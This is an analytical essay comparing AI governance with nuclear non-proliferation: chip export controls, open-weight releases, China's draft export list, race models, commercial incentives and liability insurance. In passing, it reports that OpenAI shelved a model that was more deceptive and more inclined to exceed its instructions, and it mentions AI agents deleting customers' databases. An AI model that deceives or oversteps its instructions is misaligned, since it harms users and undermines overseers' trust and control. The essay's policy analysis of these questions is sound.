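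An AI treaty would also need to offer something to countries that agreed to limits. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, in which the leading countries would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely and jointly deny key inputs to countries that stayed out. Under the NPT, a country can renounce the bomb and still have nuclear power, because ordinary reactor fuel is not enriched enough for a weapon. But the AI model that writes a country's software may also be able to find security flaws in its neighbour's, so a country that renounced dangerous AI might have to give up many of the benefits too.

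### Chips in place of uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming each chip and its recipient, and owners would report every resale or move. Officials would also supervise the disposal of old chips so that nobody could secretly resell them.

Their case rests on how much computing a leading model needs. Take again a training run of 10²⁶ operations on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023. The run needs

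10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the developer needs about 32,000 chips. No terrorist group could buy that many unnoticed, and most governments would struggle to. The chip supply chain is also narrower than the one for enriched uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

Chips have an advantage over uranium because manufacturers can build controls into them. A chip with a secret key could reply to a coded message from a computer at a known location. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of that computer, because light could not make a longer round trip in that time. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a chip could disable itself if it detected that it had been moved across a border without permission.

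In other ways chips are harder to control. They are not radioactive, so a detector at a port cannot pick them out. The world also has a great many of them, and a small error in a large inventory can hide a significant quantity, as at Rokkasho. In a country with a million such chips, the 32,000 needed for the training run would be about 3% of the stock, so inspectors who could account for 96% of the chips might still miss enough for the run.

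The significant quantity for chips also keeps shrinking. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the IAEA still uses a figure of 8 kilograms. But if new chips are four times as fast, a training run that needed 32,000 chips needs only 8,000, and better training methods reduce the number further. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing used to train a model and its test scores, but their chart covers models whose training computing differed by a factor of about 1,000. A correlation over such a wide range shows that computing matters a great deal, but not that a developer with half as many chips will be far behind.

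Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison with uranium in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI has no "excludable" input, one that its owners can reliably keep from others. They point to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and expect Chinese companies to make comparable chips eventually. In their view, export controls give the leading country some time but cannot exclude others.

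### The American rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, American export controls dealt mainly with where chips went, so Chinese developers could train models on American chips without smuggling them, by renting them in data centres in other countries, such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, says its new rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions this way (BIS 2026).

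The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies if the data centre's owner takes on such customers later. Data centres that already provide such customers with significant computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

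The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it has 990 × 16, or about 15,800 units, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed above, 760 chips would need more than ten years to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations, so the rule also covers data centres much too small to train a leading model.

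It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that provides computing to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. The authorities suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, and the Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation.

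Some evidence suggests that access to chips limits Chinese developers. According to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas chips altogether (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). If the estimate is right, chips are easier to withhold than Horowitz and Kahn allow. But Moonshot would still release models, which fits their claim that controls only buy time.

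### A finished model is a file

Chip controls work best before a model exists, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with two trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 50 of them can hold the model, and 64 leave some room for its working memory. Training used 32,000 chips, 500 times as many. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the training run costs about $208 million, and running the model on 64 chips costs $192 an hour. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two halves the number of chips needed and usually loses little accuracy.

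| Task | H100-class chips | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 90 days |
| The same run with fewer chips | 8,000 | about a year |
| The same run at the American rule's threshold | 760 | more than ten years |
| Run a finished model with two trillion weights | 64 | available at once |

Running thousands of copies of a model together still takes a great many chips, so chip controls can limit a rival state that wants to automate its research or its armed forces. They do little to stop a terrorist group that needs only one copy. Nuclear controls, by contrast, have kept bombs from every terrorist group but not from several determined states. The weakness of chip controls against terrorists is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, who propose them mainly as a way to stop terrorists and small outlaw states. They recognise that chip controls are not enough, and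 also want governments to protect model weights and companies to block dangerous requests.

There are several ways to get a model without training it from scratch. A thief can copy the file and leave the original untouched, whereas a country that loses a warhead has one fewer and should notice. A four-terabyte file takes less than an hour to transfer over a connection carrying ten gigabits a second. A competitor can also imitate a model through "distillation", which is training another model on its answers to a very large number of questions. The copy is usually weaker, but its developer avoids much of the original cost. The owner can also publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone may download.

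Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling computing power, see the release of model weights as a risk with no direct nuclear parallel. Nuclear export laws don't restrict published information, but someone who reads a published bomb design still needs plutonium. A downloaded AI model is already the finished product and needs only a few dozen chips to run.

### What China's draft leaves out

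China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026 (商务部, 2026). Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they sell such technology abroad, license it to foreign users or come under foreign ownership. According to a Chinese magazine article, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the core technology of a large model would need an export licence if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion weights, or ranked among the world's top ten.

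An American rule of January 2025 used a threshold equivalent to a training run of 32,000 chips for 90 days to decide which models' weights needed an export licence. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and Morrison Foerster reports that the new chip rule has formally removed the controls on weights. The United States has therefore tightened its control of chips and dropped its specific control on finished models, while China proposes to control the models.

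China's draft would do little to stop open-weight models from spreading, however. It exempts technology that is already public, and 谢 and 黄 report that companies would get licences to publish more AI technology almost automatically. Selling a model to one foreign company could therefore be harder than publishing it for everyone. 荣 notes that Kimi K3, which has more than two trillion weights, is exempt because Moonshot has published them, while Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is also above the threshold, doesn't qualify for the exemption because it is closed. Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through apps and online services.

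This makes sense if the main aim is to keep Chinese technology companies in Chinese hands. 荣 traces the policy partly to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before Beijing blocked the deal. In July, the research firm Trivium China had said that Beijing was moving to restrict the spread of its open models abroad. The October draft was much gentler, but it is stricter about a few dangerous abilities. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 14 banned exports across all fields. According to Xinhua, one is technology that uses AI to write malicious code.

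### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the time lag

A developer can also publish a model after trying to remove its dangerous abilities. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) describes one attempt. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

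Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 percentage points from one model to the next. The removal cut that rise by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Much hacking skill is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot's customers want. Reactor operators have done something similar by replacing bomb-grade uranium in research reactors with less enriched uranium. Turning that back into bomb material takes an enrichment plant, whereas someone with Kimi's weights could try to restore the missing skills with some hacking data and rented chips. Moonshot's precaution is still worth taking because many would-be attackers will not go to that trouble, but it is a much weaker barrier than the need for an enrichment plant.

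Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the model led all open-weight models on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best closed models are still some months ahead, though estimates of the lag depend on the measure. The research group Epoch AI estimated about a year in 2024 and, using a different method, an average of about three months in 2025. Mallaby's figure for China, which makes the best open models, was eight months.

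If open models trail closed ones by eight months, an ability that first appears in a closed American model in December 2026 would be available to download by about August 2027. The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, close suspicious accounts and correct mistakes. It can do none of this to a copy running in somebody else's data centre, and it cannot recall the file. Non-proliferation therefore only delays the spread of a given ability, which gives defenders time to prepare. Eight months may be long enough to fix the software flaws that such a model would find, but it is probably too short to prepare for new pathogens, because vaccines and better ventilation take years to deploy.

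### Secrets that others can rediscover

Know-how was hard to contain even in the nuclear case. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. A French team published anyway, reporting that splitting uranium released enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible. British and American scientists later stopped publishing on fission, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that their journals no longer mentioned it. He concluded that the British and Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

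AI makes rediscovery more likely, because several companies have similar systems that can search for the same things. On 5 December 2026 the two leading American developers published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing the statement, and did not disclose their methods or name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

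The companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. But two laboratories made discoveries of this kind at about the same time, so secrecy at one would not have contained the knowledge. Suppose five other developers build comparable models within a year, and each has a 20% chance of finding such a weakness. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The true figure may be higher now that everyone knows there is something to find. The statement may have given other researchers the same kind of clue that Flyorov got from the silence of the journals.

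Secrecy can still delay the spread of a technique, though it is hard to predict for how long. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a British intelligence mathematician, invented what is now called RSA encryption, and his employers kept it secret. Three researchers in the United States reinvented it in 1977. Designers at IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking codes, in 1974, but outsiders did not publish it until about 1990. Both examples come from a time when rediscovery depended on a few people having the right idea.

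Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. If a Chinese developer were eight months behind them, it would reach the same point in August, after they had finished. Most organisations will take longer. In 2022 the US government gave itself until 2035 to protect most of its systems against quantum computers. An attacker who stores encrypted messages today can read them if the encryption is later broken. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.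 Her argument is strong here, because an American pause would not stop a rival from finding the weaknesses and might delay the discovery of others that need fixing.

### Whether to treat chips like uranium

Horowitz and Kahn have two further objections to the nuclear framework. One is that AI is useful almost everywhere, while the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. This is true, and it is why controls on AI are so much more disruptive. Restricting plutonium inconveniences a few power companies and laboratories, while restricting chips affects banks, hospitals and car makers, which then lobby for exceptions or look for other suppliers.

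They also argue that a country either has a nuclear arsenal or lacks one, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. Even North Korea's crude bombs deter attack, but nobody fears a country because it has the best AI model of 2024. This argument is persuasive about competition between states unless superintelligence gives its first owner a lasting advantage, a possibility they mention but consider unproven. It is less persuasive about terrorism, because a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen will still be able to do so in ten years, however much better the newest models are. The spread of an old model can therefore matter as much as the spread of a new one.

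In 2025 Horowitz and Kahn were unsure whether AI would help unskilled people build weapons of mass destruction. That is still uncertain, but the FBI's warnings about Artex show that AI already helps unskilled people break into computers. Horowitz and Kahn would rather rely on bodies that set standards, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. These bodies work well for companies that want to sell a drug or land at foreign airports, but they have little power over someone who downloads a model to commit a crime.

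In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) thinks nuclear-style controls may suit AI that poses serious risks, requires large resources and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to get, he suggests looking to the rules for genetic engineering. A leading model fits the first description while it is being trained on 32,000 chips, but it fits the second once its weights are public.

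The evidence therefore supports Hendrycks and colleagues on training, at least while a few companies make nearly all the best chips, and Horowitz and Kahn on almost everything after a model's release. Control is most effective after a developer has finished a model but before the model is published or stolen. Neither Washington nor Beijing has claimed much authority over whether a developer publishes a model, so companies mostly decide for themselves, partly on commercial grounds. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* that the Chinese company Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 and kept the weights to itself.

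## Commercial incentives: Bengio's objection

Companies deciding when to release a model and whether to publish its weights have to consider what it will earn them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award, thinks this is one of the big differences between AI and nuclear weapons.

In early June 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Bengio whether AI would lead to mutual deterrence, as with missiles and nuclear weapons, because everyone would be fairly good at it. Bengio acknowledged that there were analogies, but said companies can make far more money from AI than from nuclear weapons, which pushes them to go faster and faster and pay too little attention to safety. One automatic transcript, *AI Scientist Bengio* (2026), prints the reverse, "just as much money to be made with nuclear weapons". The software almost certainly dropped a "not", because Bengio was describing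 a difference, and Cooper, in *AI Pioneer Admits*, introduces the same remark with "unlike nuclear weapons".

Bengio himself uses the nuclear comparison when discussing arms control. In the Bloomberg interview he said that international coordination would probably begin with the United States and China. In *AI Scientist Bengio on Engineering Safer Agents* (2026), another interview from that week, he noted that almost 20 years passed between the first nuclear weapons and the negotiations of the early 1960s, and he wanted talks on AI to move faster. In July he told GZERO Media, in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that both countries had an interest in keeping third parties from using AI as a weapon, and should reach an agreement as they had on nuclear weapons. BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reports a similar call in September. But he doubts that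 deterrence will appear by itself as more countries get good at AI.

### One buyer or millions

A company that makes nuclear weapons has one lawful customer, its own government. The American government paid for the Manhattan Project and owned the plants. DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, accepted a fee of one dollar to avoid being accused of profiting from the war. Today's contractors earn far more. The Congressional Budget Office expects American nuclear forces to cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034. But contractors cannot sell warheads to the public, and they do not lose their customer if a Chinese manufacturer finishes a missile first.

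Governments can also decide that they have enough nuclear weapons. A state with a second-strike capability gains little from another thousand warheads, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. AI developers, however, have a commercial incentive to keep adding customers even after they have a million.

Developers earn money from each release and can lose money by waiting. Customers can quickly switch to a rival's model, sometimes by changing a few lines of code. A developer with fewer customers finds it harder to raise money for chips, and researchers who hold its shares may leave. In *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*, Bengio calls racing "a question of survival" even for companies whose leaders mean well. Investors also dislike delay. Cooper, who writes for them, warned that even a voluntary pause would lower forecasts for spending on data centres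 and chips.

Companies are spending much more on AI than the United States spent on the first atomic bombs. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and in its most expensive year it took about 0.4% of American GDP. The same share of the 2026 economy would be about $125 billion. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a combined total of about $650 billion that year, or about 2% of American GDP, mostly in AI. Some of that money goes abroad or pays for ordinary cloud computing, but the AI spending is still several times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. Anthropic alone raised about $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to the Associated Press.

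The Manhattan Project also had no revenue. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, but the company still spends roughly two dollars for every dollar it takes in. The Next Web reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore needs customers now and investors who believe it will have many more customers later.

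This money makes deterrence by sabotage harder. In the earlier example, superintelligence was worth 100 to the builder, the project cost 10 and successful sabotage brought a further punishment of 50, so the builder raced unless it thought sabotage was more than 60% likely to succeed. Suppose the builder also earns 30 from ordinary customers, and keeps it even if sabotage stops the final project. The investment of 10 becomes a profit of 20, and the threshold rises to (100 + 20) ÷ (100 + 50), or 80%. A bomb programme has no such income before it succeeds. But a company with a large business also has more to lose. If the saboteur could wreck that business too, raising the punishment to 100, the threshold would fall back to 60%. Wrecking it, however, would mean attacking services that millions of people use, which is far more likely to start a war than ruining one training run.

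Commercial development also changes who makes the decisions. Cold War governments ordered the bombs and would have suffered the retaliation. Companies mostly decide how fast to develop AI, and a company competing for customers has little reason to consider whether its next training run will alarm the Chinese government. The US government has more reason to worry about that, but acting on the concern would mean restraining some of the country's most valuable companies.

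### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition can erode safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends the model. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability of a disaster is then 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

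Suppose that both teams know each other's capability, that the leader is ahead by 0.2 and that e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win by choosing just under 0.4. It then expects about 0.4, which is better than the 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win. So the follower cuts its safety, and the leader has to respond. The pressure stops once the leader is down to 0.4, because the follower could then win only with a safety level below 0.2, and it can expect 0.2 by letting the leader win. In general,

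leader's safety = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

| Lead | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

A race is most dangerous when it is close, and adding teams usually makes it closer. If two teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and e is 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 42%, rising to 67% with five teams. All the teams would be better off if they could agree to be careful. With two teams, each can expect a payoff of about 0.44, compared with 0.75 if both always chose full safety.

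Commercial incentives enter this model through e, which is higher when the winner takes most of a huge market, because coming second is then worse. A "windfall clause", under which developers promise in advance to give away a large part of any enormous profits, would lower e by reducing the advantage of winning over losing. In the table, halving e from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the leader's safety. But e also includes fear of what a rival would do with the technology, which a promise about profits would not reduce.

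Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, since a team that knows it is close behind has a stronger reason to cut corners. This is a problem for proposals to have companies publish their progress. However, the main reason to publish it is to help companies agree on a common limit, and the model doesn't include such agreements.

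Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe showed in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that progress in safety research can raise the total risk by making racing more attractive. For example, suppose a developer would gain 30 by racing and lose 100 in a disaster, and that racing carries a 40% chance of disaster. The expected loss of 40 exceeds the gain, so the developer holds back, which leaves a 5% risk. If researchers then halve the danger of racing to 20%, the expected loss falls to 20, so the developer races and the total risk rises from 5% to 20%. Everyone would be better off only if safety research brought the danger of racing below 5%. A larger prize also increases the risk, because a developer who stood to gain 50 would have raced even at 40%.

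Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the speed of AI development comes from the prize for winning the race. In the model, three laboratories each choose how much of their computing to devote to making models more capable as AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human scientists. When they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served the laboratories' joint interests would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range.

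The three laboratories go too fast because each wants to win the prize and each counts only its own losses from a catastrophe that would ruin them all. If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, the gap in risk between racing and the common rule shrinks by more than 90% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and by 69% when it is 25%. The contest accounts for less of the gap if Gan removes the other cause first. Averaged over both orders, it accounts for 65% of the gap at the higher chance of catastrophe and 44% at the lower.

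These results agree with Bengio but support him less than they appear to. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing into research, then adjusts the strength of the contest until the model produces that figure. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of the figure the other causes don't explain, and nobody has measured its strength separately. Gan also leaves everyday revenue out of the payoffs. That revenue pays for more chips, but serving customers uses many chips that could otherwise go to research.

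The model is more useful for comparing policies. One careful laboratory achieves much less than a rule for all three, because its rivals slow down only partly. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing on safety, five times the model's normal share, still leaves a 53.6% chance of catastrophe in the high-risk case. If every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. People who want to stop proliferation recommend the opposite. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and reach foreign rivals too.

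People in experiments behave somewhat as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but also a growing risk, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind all encouraged unsafe development, and attitudes to risk alone could not explain it. The stakes were far lower than in a real race, but the experiment probably understates the problem in one way, because participants bore the risks they took, whereas a developer's mistakes could harm everyone.

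### What the companies did

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic withdrew the commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

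Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons, none of them about revenue. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so they did little to persuade governments or other companies to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company alone might be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable intelligence services.

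Under its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that its own is safe. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors who will soon have a similar model have strong safety measures, and it has yet to match them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous situation in Armstrong's model. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to pausing.

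Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. This is a serious argument, and Gan's result about a single restrained laboratory gives it some support. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop. Anthropic also wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of competition it expected, before the promise had forced it to choose.

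Competition has also had some good effects. Anthropic says that its original policy led it to build stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Companies that want to look responsible may copy each other's precautions as well as products, at least while the precautions are affordable.

Several employees left in the autumn of 2026 because they thought this was not enough. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and accused both of recklessness in the race to build self-improving AI. Coxon told TIME that colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and were trying to do their own work as safely as they could. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies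 accountable*, wrote that competition makes every leading company underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". People who resign are not a fair sample of the staff, since the contented ones stay. But those who left had seen the work from inside, gave up well-paid jobs and described the same pressure Bengio had.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February policy change. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures from a range of people, including safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. Most signatories were judging Anthropic from outside, so the statement adds little evidence about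 the company's safety work. The first day of trading is better evidence about incentives. The shares rose 17%, according to the Associated Press, so doubts about safety evidently did not put many investors off.

Bengio had gone further in October, writing in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026) that safety efforts sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He agreed that chief executives face real constraints from shareholders, profit incentives and the race they believe they are in, but rejected these as reasons to continue. He compared the situation to 1946, when the Baruch Plan failed because, in his view, neither side would be first to leave the race. He had an interest in the outcome, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit AI laboratory with no shareholders that wants to hire the people he was urging to leave.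 Canada and Germany have promised LawZero more than $200 million, about what the four big technology companies planned to invest every three hours.

Calling the race a matter of survival is in some tension with blaming companies for running it. In September, Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that the race "is not a law of nature" and that the companies could slow down if they chose. The two statements are compatible if slowing down is possible but would harm the company. A laboratory that stopped would lose customers and perhaps its independence, but its directors would not go to jail. Bengio told the Security Council not to count on companies choosing to slow down.

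### The companies' reply

The companies deny that they put sales before safety, and OpenAI has some evidence to support its denial. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted by Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, it was more deceptive than earlier models and more inclined to exceed its instructions when pursuing a task. OpenAI had also recently paused work on other models. In other cases of restraint, Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic and OpenAI decided to withhold their cryptography methods.

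OpenAI's decision to skip a model shows that a company can resist the pressure to release. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was roughly unchanged over the two months to late November. The decision may be partly responsible, but there are other possible causes, and OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. However, OpenAI skipped only one model and kept competing, and GPT-6.2 Astra soon followed. Jackson gives the company credit but objects to a private company deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A different board, or the same board with less money, might have decided otherwise.

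Company leaders have also asked governments to restrain them all. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that they asked the United Nations in September to set controls. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia, agreed to a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence, which requires four layers of safety controls and audits. A company caught in a race like Armstrong's would prefer a common rule to racing, so its support for one could be sincere, though sceptics may suspect a public relations exercise. However, the accord is a weak rule, with no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race because each laboratory still gains as much as before from going faster.

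### Customers, courts and insurers

Bengio's objection would be much weaker if safety were profitable, and sometimes it is. A business that lets an AI agent run its software wants the agent to follow instructions, and Bengio describes the lack of reliability as a problem for deployment as well as for science. A developer whose agents delete customers' databases will lose those customers. But customers pay mainly to avoid harm to themselves. A bank that rents a model is no worse off if the same model could help a stranger make a virus, so it has little reason to pay extra for one that couldn't. Bengio says the industry still invests far more in capability than in safety.

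Liability law can make developers pay for harm to strangers. Suppose releasing a model three months early would earn a company $2 billion but add a 1% chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so a company that had to pay for all of it would wait. But if the company's assets are worth $100 billion, bankruptcy limits its loss to that amount. Its expected loss is then only $1 billion, so it releases the model.

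Compulsory insurance would help because the company has to pay before anything goes wrong. Cover for $300 billion of the damage would add at least $3 billion to its premium, more than it gains by hurrying. In his speech to the Security Council, Bengio called for licences and compulsory liability insurance, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. He had already suggested in 2024, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, that governments should clarify developers' liability.

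The nuclear power industry shows how well this can work and what its limits are. In March 1979, an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor after about three months of commercial service and nearly bankrupted its owner. Other power companies realised that one careless operator could turn the public against all of them. By the end of the year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades every American plant. Their shared insurer uses those grades to help set premiums, so a badly run plant costs its owner more even if nothing goes wrong. AI companies may have a similar interest in policing each other. BNN Bloomberg reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun work on a common standards body.

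But nuclear insurance does not cover the worst accidents. When American insurers refused to take on the full risk in the 1950s, Congress limited the industry's liability. The limit is now about $16 billion, roughly a tenth of what Japan expects to spend on the Fukushima disaster of 2011. AI insurers would find it even harder to set prices, because they have no record of large accidents. And no policy can pay out after a catastrophe that destroys the insurer and everyone it might compensate. Insurance therefore works well for deleted databases and stolen data, and partly for a shutdown of the banking system, but it does not address the disasters that worry Bengio most.

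### Weapons made without a profit motive

Governments made nuclear weapons carelessly without a profit motive, which suggests that profit is not the main cause of carelessness. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, the Soviet Union's main plutonium plant, after its cooling system failed. The authorities eventually moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area, and did not admit the accident until 1989. The plant had earlier poured radioactive waste into the Techa river, which villagers drank from.

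Two weeks after the Mayak explosion, a reactor at Windscale in north-west England caught fire while making material for British bombs. The government wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international agreement could ban testing, and engineers had altered the fuel to increase production, which reduced the margin of safety. Officials destroyed milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, kept the inquiry's full report secret, partly because he feared it would harm nuclear cooperation with the United States.

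The American record is not much better. In December 1949 staff at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine over the surrounding countryside in an experiment on detecting Soviet plutonium plants. The site still holds about 200 million litres of radioactive waste in underground tanks, some of which have leaked. Cleaning it up will take decades and hundreds of billions of dollars. In 1954 a hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, and its fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

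Fear of a rival made these programmes careless, and fear of losing customers may do the same to AI companies. In Armstrong's model, it makes no difference whether a team minds losing because of money or because of national survival. Bengio recognised this in his 2024 paper, which warns of carelessness under pressure from "a military arms race, or a commercial equivalent". The contrast he drew in the Bloomberg interview therefore needs some qualification, because a programme can be careless without a commercial motive.

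Commercial incentives affect how many programmes there are and how easily they stop. Only governments raced to build nuclear weapons, and there were never more than a few at a time. They could slow down once they had enough weapons, and several agreed to do so. The United States alone has a dozen or more commercial AI developers, all with investors to satisfy, and governments want both the tax revenue and the military advantage from AI. AI therefore has a commercial race in addition to the rivalry between states.

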